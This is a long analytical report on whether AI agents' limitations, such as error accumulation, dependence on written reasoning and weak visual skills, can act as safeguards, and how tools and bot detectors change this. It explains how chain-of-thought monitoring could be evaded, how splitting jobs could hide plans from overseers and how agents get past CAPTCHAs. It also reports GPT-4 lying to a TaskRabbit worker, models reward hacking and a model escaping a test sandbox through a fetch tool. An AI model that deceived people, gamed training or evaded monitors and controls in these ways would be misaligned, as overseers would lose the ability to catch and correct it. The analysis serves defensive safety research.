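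A constant error rate cannot explain everything, because it would put the first error at about the same move, on average, in any large puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Its error rate also varied widely between puzzles, from about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi to only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. The error rate on one puzzle would not have predicted the breaking point on the other.

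### When one mistake leads to the next

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that required no planning. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models did a single step almost perfectly. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven small and medium-sized models in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its error rate were constant, its accuracy would be about 95.5% per step, well below its near-perfect accuracy at the start.

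To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. When they corrected every past answer, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, so the length of the record did some harm. When they inserted wrong answers instead, accuracy fell further, and it kept falling as they added more. Models with more than 200 billion parameters had almost no trouble with a long record if it was correct, but errors in the record still led them to make more. This is probably because training rewards a model for continuing a text in the same vein, and a text full of mistakes usually continues with more of them. People, by contrast, tend to get better at a repetitive task with practice.

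The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason in writing before answering, which were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong record as with a correct one. Deleting the earlier turns helped models that did not reason. An attacker could therefore fix much of this weakness by turning on reasoning and adding a few lines of software to delete earlier turns.

In a final test, models received many words at once and had to return the total. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time.

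| Model | Steps in one turn | Constant accuracy per step that this implies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both leading models of 2025, differed by less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step, but GPT-5 managed 18 times as many steps. If each model's accuracy stayed constant, a safeguard that relied on 500-step jobs being too long would have stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro about 61% of the time, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 about a quarter of the time, and GPT-5 about 5% of the time.

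Adding numbers is much simpler than operating a computer network, where there are many possible actions and a plan may have to change. But Sinha and colleagues also saw past errors lead to new ones in more realistic tests of agents. Current models probably do considerably better on long jobs than those of 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the games in ARC-AGI-3, which require long series of sensible moves.

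### A million steps without an error

An attacker does not have to wait for a more accurate model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Its system splits the job so that each request covers a single move. The request contains the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which the system passes to the next request. No request includes the earlier history, so old mistakes can't lead to new ones.

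The system also asks for every move several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers are the same, the correct answer wins a step with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

and the whole job of s steps succeeds with that probability raised to the power s. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a single attempt at each of the million moves would practically never succeed. With a required lead of three votes, which is what Meyerson and colleagues used, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of finishing without an error. If errors are independent, even a model that is wrong one time in ten would finish 98% of the time with a lead of eight. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long jobs cost little more per step than short ones.

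Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting barely helped, but they took the vote only after a whole chain of steps. At 99% accuracy per step, an answer that depends on 500 steps is right less than 1% of the time, so the correct answer rarely gets any votes. Voting after every step avoids this problem.

The main danger for this method is that several attempts may make the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues found more moves with two wrong votes than independent errors would produce. They got fewer such moves by discarding replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, both signs of confused reasoning, but one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

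The demonstration was much easier than most real work because the researchers supplied a strategy that always works and knew in advance how to divide the job. Nobody can give an agent a list of steps for breaking into an unfamiliar network. Voting also lowers accuracy when a model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes reduces its success rate to 23%. Voting would not help a model that systematically misreads clocks, but it removes the occasional slips that usually ruin long jobs made up of easy steps.

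Errors on long jobs are therefore a poor barrier, because they depend heavily on the software around the model and a small improvement in accuracy can end them. Splitting the work into many requests could also make monitoring harder, because each request would contain only one harmless-looking step and an overseer would have to piece the plan together.

### Why a model has to write to reason at length

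The Qwen3 models stopped repeating their errors when they reasoned in writing. A related weakness, that models struggle with long step-by-step work unless they can reason in writing, may be more useful. Sinha and colleagues found that without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add up more than about six numbers from the dictionary. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning counterpart of DeepSeek-V3, managed over 100.

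Models need to write out long reasoning because of how they are built. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers (94 in Qwen3-235B). Each layer can use what lower layers have computed for the same token and for earlier ones, but results travel only upwards. At the top, the model produces a token, which then enters the stack at the bottom. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains that writing is therefore the only way for a result from a higher layer to get back to a lower one.

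To work out ((17 + 5) × 3 − 8) × 4, for instance, a model needs the result of each operation before it can start the next. If it has to answer immediately, it must do all four operations in sequence in a single pass through its layers, and each operation may take several layers. If it writes "22" first, it can use all its layers again for the next operation. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps a model can take between one written token and the next. People don't have this limit, since they can think silently for an hour.

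The limit applies to steps that must happen in order. A transformer can do many things in parallel, such as looking up several facts. It can also use extra tokens, even meaningless ones, to do more parallel work, but these tokens do not add layers.

A group at Google DeepMind has proposed measuring the limit by opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation in a system that does not pass through something people can read, such as written text. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns this measure into a definition AI companies could use to report how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow.

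The number of layers limits how many steps in a row a model can compute without writing, but models have been working far below that limit. Ninety-four layers leave room for more than six additions, especially since a model could add pairs of numbers in parallel. Models can therefore get much better at reasoning without writing, even if their design stays the same.

### What models can solve without writing

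Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, measured this growth by having models answer math problems immediately, without written reasoning. On a set of 907 fairly easy problems, mostly from school competitions, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% this way and 51% when the question appeared five times in the prompt, compared with 90.6% with written reasoning. Without writing anything, it solved about half of the problems that it estimated would take a good competitor three to four minutes.

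Counting from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer helped Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as repeating the question. Models released before 2024 could not use such filler text. The effect first appeared in Claude 3 Opus, but nobody noticed it until several generations later, which suggests that people may be slow to notice changes in what models can do without reasoning in writing.

In a second set of tests, reported in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt asked models questions that chain facts together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The model has to recall the age before it can identify the element.

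| Correct without written reasoning | GPT-4 (2023) | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with 5 to 7 operations | 10.8% | 54.7% | 68.3% |
| Chains of two facts | 9.7% | 31% | 60% |
| Chains of three facts | 3.9% | 7% | 34% |
| Chains of four facts | at or near chance | at or near chance | at or near chance |

The models got these results with the help of repeated questions or filler text. Google does not let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround and discarded any answer that came back with reasoning. There is a small chance that some hidden reasoning got through and raised the scores.

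Progress differs between developers. GPT-5.1 solved 15.7% of the arithmetic problems at the first reading, hardly more than GPT-4o's 15.0%. But the best score rose quickly. In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. One of his test questions was to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

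Models chain familiar facts more easily than new ones. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models further on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models could not combine two invented facts, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. An agent planning an attack on an unfamiliar system would have to combine new facts, so tests on well-known facts may overstate what it could plan without writing. However, when Greenblatt put the facts in the prompt as tables, Claude Opus 4.5 followed chains of three perfectly and chains of four more than 75% of the time.

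Evidence from 2026 on models' need to reason in writing is mixed. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on multiplication, arithmetic and counting variables in code. Meaningless filler improved many models' scores, by up to 13 percentage points. The models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning was also uneven. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of four-digit multiplications right without writing out any steps, but almost none of the problems with five to seven nested operations.

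The same experiments give some reasons for caution about filler. In one setting, filler helped even when Baherwani and colleagues prevented the model from using the question while processing the filler, so the model can't have been using the extra tokens to work on the problem. They also trained Qwen3-235B with two methods meant to strengthen the effect, but neither produced a lasting benefit.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tracked how the ability emerged in models trained for the study. The models could state a person's birth year almost perfectly when they had learned it directly, but most were close to guessing when they had to reach it through a second person. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, answered about half correctly, and they lost most of their advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. This fits with Greenblatt's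 results, since frontier models are much larger. It also suggests that longer chains will become possible as models grow, though each extra step may need a large increase in size.

### The case for reading a model's reasoning

By late 2025, leading models could chain two or three facts without writing anything down, while GPT-5 could carry out over two thousand simple steps in writing. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, call this gap a "fragile opportunity" for AI safety. They argue that the most serious harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of a company's servers, require long planning, and that a transformer cannot plan at length without writing down intermediate results. It learned to write from human text, so by default people can understand what it writes. A monitor, usually another AI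 model, can therefore read the plan before the agent acts on it.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might reveal its plan in writing. On hard tasks, it can't do the task without writing out its reasoning. On easier ones, it tends to write out of a habit it acquired in training. Monitoring has some security in the first case, because a model that stopped writing would also lose the ability to carry out the plan. It has less in the second, because the next round of training can change the habit. They think it unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from each.

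When models exploit flaws in their training tasks, their reasoning often makes this explicit, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Monitors that read the reasoning have caught more misbehaviour than monitors that saw only the actions. The reasoning can also show that a model has detected that it is being tested, or that it has failed for a trivial reason such as a bug in the test.

As a safeguard, a model's need to reason in writing has clear advantages over its inability to solve a puzzle. It does not depend on the model failing at anything, so a more capable model does not automatically weaken it. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep written reasoning, because it makes their models much more capable. Repeated reasoning can also give a monitor more chances to catch a dangerous plan. If the monitor has a 30% chance of recognising the plan each time the agent reasons about it, and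 the agent has to do so ten times, the monitor has a 97% chance of catching it at least once. But this assumes the chances are independent, and a plan that escapes notice once may do so every time for the same reason.

A model's need to reason in writing mainly helps developers oversee their own models. It is of little use to a website operator, who can't see a visiting agent's reasoning. Some developers don't show the full text even to their own customers.

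An agent that uses tools may still need to write. If it saves an intermediate result in a file or runs a calculation as code, it leaves a record, but the overseer then has to read the files and code as well as the reasoning. If the agent passes part of the work to another model, someone must monitor that model too.

The argument still depends on dangerous acts requiring long reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues call an open question. Planning a theft over several weeks almost certainly requires it, but adding a subtle flaw to a program that the agent is already editing may not. A safety case based on written reasoning therefore needs an inability argument too. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes that developers test what dangerous things a model can do without written reasoning, and show that it could not cause a catastrophe that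 way.

### How written reasoning could stop being informative

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sorts the ways that monitoring a model's reasoning can fail by which step fails first. There may be no written reasoning, or nobody may be able to read it. The text may be readable but have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Even accurate text may add nothing to what the monitor could learn from the model's actions.

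As models get better at reasoning without writing, their written steps gradually become less useful for overseeing them. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model able to take two steps in its head for each one it writes could reason twice as deeply in a text of the same length. An overseer would then see only half of the reasoning. The text might still look complete, because nothing marks the missing steps.

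A change in model design could have a much faster effect. Written reasoning takes a lot of computation because it can run to thousands of tokens, so several groups are developing models that reason in hidden states instead. These models feed lists of numbers back into themselves in place of words, which removes the limit that the layers impose on unwritten reasoning. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes one such system, which answers questions that require linking two facts about as well as written reasoning does, and faster.

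It may be possible to translate hidden states back into text, but according to *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), it is unclear whether the translations would be as useful to a monitor as reasoning the model wrote itself. If a leading developer adopted a model that reasons in hidden states because it was cheaper, the main reason for relying on written reasoning to monitor models would disappear with a single release.

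The text can also fail to reflect why a model acted, because a model may settle on an answer early and then write a plausible justification for it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested whether each passage of reasoning changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On difficult science questions, 42% of the reasoning texts from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had at least one passage that did. For a smaller version of the model answering questions about everyday ethics, the figure was 15%.

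The other texts may still have value, since many small contributions can add up and a text can describe a decision correctly without causing it. But the lower figure for the ethical questions is consistent with models depending on their writing mainly for hard problems. The comparison is loose because the two models differ in size.

Pressure to save money can make written reasoning harder to monitor. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, and another AI model then rated how complete and readable its reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. The average fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on one set of science questions. Research groups have also found that training or instructions can lead models to omit revealing information from their written reasoning. Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor into reaching the wrong conclusion, as it did in the PyPI incident.

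Developers can try to preserve this weakness, unlike most of those that CAPTCHAs rely on. Anwar and colleagues gave their model, whose reasoning had been shortened, further training that rewarded reasoning that made the answer easier to predict. The model regained 56% of the lost quality and kept 80% of the reduction in length. The researchers report that Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model from autumn 2026, still generally writes out its reasoning, but they say that recent models' growing ability to work without doing so already casts doubt on the future of this kind of monitoring. Further training can encourage a model to write down what it is doing, but the overseer is relying only on that habit if the model no longer needs the text to carry out a dangerous plan.

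## Experiments that give models tools

Most of the weaknesses described so far were found in tests of models without tools, but an agent that encounters a safeguard usually has at least a browser and often a way to run code. Several research groups have tested the same model on the same task with and without tools.

### Rotation puzzles and a 0.006-second program

The simplest comparison is in *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM*, by Fehrensen and Hubler (2026) of Bern University of Applied Sciences. They collected three kinds of CAPTCHA from the darknet, a part of the internet that people reach through anonymity software. In the first, the visitor clicks the only ring with a gap. In the second, the visitor turns the centre of a picture in steps of 45 degrees until it lines up with its surroundings. In the third, the visitor selects the squares that show insects.

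Many visitors to these sites switch off JavaScript, the code that lets a web page record mouse movements, so the sites can't check how a visitor reaches the answer. In *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*, Pogorelec (2026) points out that this leaves only a shape-matching problem, which ordinary software solved decades ago.

Fehrensen and Hubler wrote programs that used no AI model to solve the ring and rotation puzzles. Each program solved all ten of its test puzzles. The researchers then tested models alone and models that could call the program for its answer.

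| Puzzles solved out of ten | Ring, alone | Ring, with program | Rotation, alone | Rotation, with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |

GPT-4o and Grok did no better on the rotation puzzles than guessing, which would solve one in eight. Gemini took 67 seconds per puzzle, while the program took 0.006 seconds.

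The models could often recognize the answer but not measure it. Grok correctly described the open ring in one puzzle as the cyan ring in the lower middle, but the coordinates it gave were too far off to count as correct. When the researchers showed it eight copies of each rotation puzzle, each turned to a different angle, it picked the right one six or seven times out of ten. The insect puzzles need recognition rather than measurement, and Gemini solved all ten without help.

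Gemini did worse with the rotation program than the program did by itself, because it replaced two of the program's correct answers with wrong ones. One picture lined up best at about 129 degrees, and the program returned 135, the nearest position the site accepts. Gemini detected the slight misalignment but chose 315 degrees, which left the centre upside down. The two changes left its score a fifth lower than the program's, although it still solved one more puzzle than it had without the program. When the researchers gave it the unrounded angles, it accepted every one.

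Ten puzzles is a small sample. A solver with a true pass rate of 74% would get all ten right about one time in twenty, and the difference between Gemini's seven and eight could easily be chance, but the jump from one to ten is too large to be luck. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, which the researchers used because they wanted to limit the randomness in the models' answers and OpenAI's newer models no longer offer a setting for that. A bigger limitation is that somebody had already written a program for exactly this puzzle, whereas an agent that meets an unfamiliar puzzle has to write its own.

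### Long calculations and chess

Agents can easily write their own programs for the long puzzles in Apple's experiment. In *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model, had to solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks without a program, by listing all 127 moves. It got 22 moves right, then put the fifth disk on top of the smaller third one and continued with illegal moves until move 63, when it reported that every disk had reached its destination.

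A program stores the position of the disks exactly, so it cannot lose its place like this. The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested failed even when they were given the solution method, whereas similar models succeeded by writing a program. Such a program takes about ten lines, however many disks there are. If those lines are correct, so are all 1,023 moves needed for ten disks.

Chess is too hard for a ten-line program, but programs far stronger than any human player are free to download. An agent that can run one only has to enter the position and copy the move. It should also stop making illegal moves, because a chess program considers only legal ones. Queen's rating drops by more than 2,000 points without its built-in chess network, which gives a rough idea of how much such a program helps. However, the agent also takes on the program's weaknesses, so one that played Go through KataGo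 would be vulnerable to the cyclic attack.

Tools help less when the model still has to draw the conclusions itself. *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026) tested models on Clue, the board game in which players work out who committed a murder, and gave some of them a table for tracking the remaining possibilities. The table substantially improved their play in long games, but GPT-4o-mini still made wrong deductions at about the same rate. In chess, a version of Claude Opus chose illegal moves even when given a list of the legal ones. A chess program avoids this problem because it chooses the move and the model only has to copy it.

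A barrier that depends on long calculation or search will therefore not stop an agent that can run code, as long as the agent knows a method or can get a program that implements one.

### Seeing and measuring with code

Models also use code to examine images. They can enlarge a detail, rotate an image, or measure a distance in pixels instead of estimating it. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested this on 1,391 multiple-choice puzzles like those in IQ tests. Some use geometric shapes and others use realistic images of objects and scenes. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, attempted all the puzzles twice, once with a tool for running code and once without.

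| | Realistic: o3 alone | With code | People | Geometric: o3 alone | With code | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picturing objects in 3D | 48.6% | 96.4% | 96.7% | 23.8% | 35.2% | 85.0% |
| Rotating figures | 40.2% | 91.8% | 98.3% | 41.9% | 68.2% | 93.3% |
| Completing a grid | 62.3% | 75.3% | 96.7% | 35.5% | 46.8% | 88.3% |
| Finding the odd one out | 59.1% | 69.8% | 98.3% | 31.1% | 52.8% | 91.7% |
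| Continuing a sequence | 69.0% | 80.0% | 98.3% | 36.8% | 48.9% | 93.3% |
| Average | 55.8% | 82.7% | 97.7% | 33.8% | 50.4% | 90.3% |

When o3 could use code, it did about as well as people on 3D visualization puzzles with realistic objects, but it was still 50 points behind them on puzzles with geometric shapes. A defender therefore can't tell from one set of puzzles whether tools remove a model's 3D weakness in general.

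Testing only the newest models without tools can also mislead a defender. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models of 2026, solved 35.1% of the realistic rotation puzzles without tools, which makes rotation look like a current weakness. The older o3, using code, had solved 91.8% of them. It also averaged higher on the realistic puzzles overall than any of the three 2026 frontier models in the study, the best of which reached 78.2% without tools.

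The comparison is limited because each model attempted each puzzle only once in each condition. With code, o3 also had more computation to work with, so the gain does not come from image processing alone. Even when Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave GPT-4o an accurate written description of some of the puzzles, it got between 10% and 17% of them wrong, depending on the puzzle type.

For more recent models, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, has the best comparison. The tools were a cropping tool and a small computer environment for running code on the image or document. In one test, the models read specialised charts, such as wind roses and contour maps. In another, they wrote a program to rebuild an industrial part from pictures of it. This test was scored by the overlap between the rebuilt part and the real one, where 1 is perfect.

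| Without tools → with tools | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised charts | 36.6% → 84.2% | 29.6% → 83.0% | 42.6% → 86.2% |
| Rebuilding parts | 0.376 → 0.675 | 0.366 → 0.821 | 0.437 → 0.843 |
| Professional documents | 82.7% → 87.1% | 83.4% → 85.5% | 85.4% → 85.1% |

On charts, tools mattered far more than the choice of model. Claude Fable 5.1 beat Claude Opus 5 by 13 points when neither had tools and by about 3 when both did. In rebuilding parts, a model could use tools to look at its own attempt and correct it. Tools made little difference with long professional documents, where all three models already did well. They also made little difference in research mathematics, where Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, rose only from 91.3% to 93.9%.

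### Counting, pointing and reacting in time

Tools have done less to fix models' weakness at exact counting. *ToolVision* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to use visual tools. On a test of counting objects in photographs, its average error fell from 44.7 objects to 11.6, a 74% reduction, though some of that may come from the training rather than the tools. A CAPTCHA that asks for the exact number would still stop a model that is off by about a dozen on average. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also saw o3 miscount while using code.

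Pointing at small targets has been easier to fix. *Section 6*, an online summary of Anthropic's test results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores for finding buttons and icons in screenshots of professional software. Each target covers less than a thousandth of the screen, or about 45 by 45 pixels on a standard high-definition display. Tools raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.7% to 83.1% and Claude Mythos Preview's from 79.5% to 92.8%, removing about three fifths of the errors in each case. Many of the remaining errors would still matter in a long job. If a job takes twenty such clicks and any miss ruins it, an agent with 92.8% accuracy would finish 22% of the time, compared with 1% at 79.5%, Mythos Preview's accuracy without tools.

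*CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same skills on the 20 CAPTCHA types that Luo and colleagues had collected, using added software that makes a model record what is in the picture and check its plan before acting. With each of three commercial models, the software raised the pass rate by 21 to 26 percentage points over a commercial browser agent running the same model. Puzzles about relations between separate objects became much easier to automate, but exact counting, precise geometry and actions in a fixed order remained difficult, which fits the earlier finding that models struggle to click icons in order.

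There is less evidence on real-time tasks, because all of these comparisons used still pictures and allowed plenty of time. Models may be too slow for these tasks. Gemini spent an average of 75 seconds on each rotation puzzle even when it had the program's answer, so it could not have responded to something shown for one second. A program that monitors the screen and reacts by itself could be fast enough, but the agent would need to have it ready before the task begins.

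### Knowing when to trust a tool

Gemini's mistake in the Bern study is part of a broader problem, which is that a model has to decide when a tool is worth using and whether to believe the result. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six open models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image. None was a frontier model. Across five sets of questions about fine detail, the tool changed accuracy by between −3.7 and +21.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the questions. Most of the improvement came from a minority of attempts in which the model used the tool well.

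The researchers then replaced every enlarged detail with a random piece of the same picture. Two of the models, DeepEyes and Thyme, scored about the same as before, so the tool's output had hardly affected their answers. Mini-o3 fell from 87.8% to 23.6% on one set of questions. It often detected the wrong piece and called the tool again, and in 84.8% of attempts it reached the limit on tool calls. Wang, Peng and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, because it rewards a correct final answer regardless of how the model used its tools.

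Models can also rely on a tool too much. *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that access to code raised final scores in mathematics by up to 19.3 percentage points, but the models' written reasoning became shallower. It also became less coherent the more often they called the tool. Tools may therefore make a model more capable while making its reasoning harder for an overseer to follow.

Poor judgement about tools is still a weak barrier, because whoever builds the agent can decide for the model which tools to trust. GPT-4o and Grok solved all ten rotation puzzles by copying the program's answers without question, and the program also solved all ten without a model. An agent that has to find its way through an unfamiliar network gets less help, since nobody can tell it in advance which tools to trust. Bad decisions could well spoil its plan there, but an overseer could not know when that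 would happen.

### People as tools

A model can get around nearly any odd weakness by hiring a person. This was already clear in 2023, before models could do much with a browser. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI, had it try to get a CAPTCHA solved by a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer.

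The test is weaker evidence of independent planning than many retellings suggest, because researchers helped GPT-4 and carried out its actions on the web. But it does show that a model that lacks a skill can still use language well enough to get help from someone who has it.

Ordinary attackers don't need a cover story, because some services sell CAPTCHA answers without asking what they are for. Fehrensen and Hubler excluded these services for ethical and legal reasons and because they did not scale well enough for the study. An attacker may not share these reservations, so studies of this kind understate what a whole system can do.

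Hiring people can expose an agent that needs to stay unnoticed. The agent has to reach them over the internet, pay them and wait for an answer, and each of these steps can leave a record. The TaskRabbit worker became suspicious without any training in what to look for. A developer can also block its own agents from contacting such workers, whereas a website can't control whom its visitors hire.

### What it would cost to deny tools

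A developer could try to preserve a weakness by withholding the tools that remove it, but this would hurt performance on some tasks more than others. By Anthropic's figures, Claude Fable 5.1 would do just as well on professional documents without them, but its score on specialised charts would fall by half. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's guide for customers, advises giving the model tools to crop and zoom when it works with charts and dense images. Anthropic also found that using code on images can cost much less than longer reasoning alone, so a developer who withheld code might pay more for worse results.

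Much of the work that customers want from agents is impossible without tools. Toolathlon, one of the tests in the same document, has 108 tasks in office work, online retail and data analysis. The tasks all require tools, and the test provides more than 600 of these in 32 applications. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 77.8% of the tasks at the first attempt.

Suppose a developer accepts all this and runs an agent that can't run code, use the web or contact outsiders. Without those tools, the agent may be unable to rotate a picture reliably. But nearly all of the protection comes from the restrictions, which would still prevent it from sending stolen files anywhere if it became excellent at rotating pictures.

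A restriction also need not fail just because the next model is better at puzzles. It can still have gaps, though, and a capable model is more likely to find them. While preparing its tests, Anthropic found that a model could misuse a tool for fetching web pages to run its own code outside the closed test environment. Anthropic then limited the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. Restricting a single agent may also achieve little if it works with others. In the Clue experiment, when only a minority of players had the tracking table, the whole group's accusations were nearly as accurate as when every player had one.

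An easier option is to allow tools and record their use. As long as a model needs outside help with some step, an overseer can watch for its requests and stop an agent that contacts a CAPTCHA-solving service or downloads a program its assigned task doesn't require. But the requests may stop once the model can do the step itself. On the geometric rotation puzzles, o3 needed code to reach 68.2%, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 84.8% without tools.

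## Field measurements of bot detectors and traps for AI agents

Many websites supplement puzzles with a detector that inspects each visitor's browser, network address and behaviour. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 shows no puzzle. It gives each visit a score, and the website decides which scores to accept. Cloudflare's Turnstile also checks the browser in the background and at most asks the visitor to tick a box. Getting better at visual puzzles does not directly help a model get past such services, so separate tests are needed to measure how well they stop agents that can solve puzzles.

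### Conflicting results for commercial detectors

In October 2026 the company Proof of Human tested three AI agents against several commercial detectors, with 20 runs for each combination. hCaptcha detected 0% to 16% of the runs, depending on the agent, and Turnstile detected none. reCAPTCHA v3 detected 72% to 100%, but it missed every run by a scripted browser disguised as a person's, so it was probably reacting to how the agents' browsers were set up. An agent that can write and run such a script might also avoid detection.

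These numbers are rough. Neither 16% nor 72% is possible with exactly 20 runs, so some runs presumably dropped out. Zero detections in 20 runs is also consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 14%.

Proof of Human also sells a competing detector. *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, an earlier test by the same group, compared five detectors, including the group's own, and found detection rates from 33% to 87%. In *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet*, which advertises the product, Roundtable says that reCAPTCHA v3 fails to detect agents in real browsers, and gives a trial with OpenAI's Operator as an example. Google may have improved reCAPTCHA since then, or the agents of October 2026 may have been easier to recognise. hCaptcha, which has the opposite commercial interest, maintained in February 2026 that its service still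 worked against agents.

The best independent evidence comes from Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*. Early in 2026 they set up nine websites with different safeguards and sent six AI agents to them. To succeed, an agent had to fill in a form, including a code that changed with every visit. The table counts an agent as stopped if it failed with every model tried in its ordinary settings.

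| Safeguard | Agents stopped, out of six |
|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 1 (Skyvern) |
| Turnstile | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |
| Cloudflare's blocking of bots and AI crawlers | 1 (Crawl4AI) |
| Anubis, which makes the browser do a calculation | 0 |
| Prosopo, a CAPTCHA | 3 (Crawl4AI, BrowserUse, Skyvern) |
| Free tools combined, including Anubis and Prosopo | 3 (Crawl4AI, BrowserUse, Skyvern) |
| Cloudflare tools combined, including Turnstile | 2 (Crawl4AI, ChatGPT Agent) |

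OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome got past everything when they used Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenClaw is open-source, so an attacker could easily obtain it.

Prosopo was the most effective single safeguard, but some of its success came from flaws in the agent software. Claude for Chrome, running Claude Opus 4.5, found the right place to click but failed to click there. OpenClaw passed with the same model.

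The two tests' results differ most for reCAPTCHA v3, which let five of the six agents through in early 2026. The tests used different agents at different times, and the websites may have required different minimum scores. Detection also depends on the agent's network address. Fayolle and colleagues ran some agents from a university network with a good reputation. Even simple programs that openly identified themselves as automated got past Cloudflare's bot blocking from there, because it stopped only traffic from known data centres. Attackers can also get addresses with good reputations. The cloud versions of BrowserUse and Skyvern each connected through more than 30 networks, many of them apparently home internet connections, and only 1–2% of their addresses looked like a data centre's. A detection rate measured on one network may therefore be a poor guide to how often an attacker on another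 would be detected.

Fayolle and colleagues could still tell all six agents from people by combining technical traces, including the IP address, browser details such as fonts and plugins, and the first message of the encrypted connection, which varies with the software that sends it. ChatGPT Agent's first message was unique to it. Claude for Chrome runs inside the user's own browser and sent the same kinds of first message as ordinary Chrome, so detecting it required other traces.

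Attempts to hide often made agents easier to detect. Crawl4AI passed reCAPTCHA v3 with its ordinary settings but failed in stealth mode, probably because the disguise made its browser properties inconsistent. BrowserUse's stealth mode connected almost entirely from IP addresses with a reputation for abuse.

The human visits in this study were the researchers' own, made with Chrome and Firefox on two laptops. Visitors to a real website have thousands of combinations of devices, extensions and settings, some of which will look as odd as an agent's, so the study cannot show how many people such a detector would wrongly flag. Vendors publish figures on false alarms. According to the analyst firm AIMultiple, the security company DataDome reports that fewer than one person sees a challenge for every 10,000 it serves. AIMultiple measured a block rate of 16.0% across 92 websites that use DataDome,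 so the low rate of false alarms may come partly from blocking so little.

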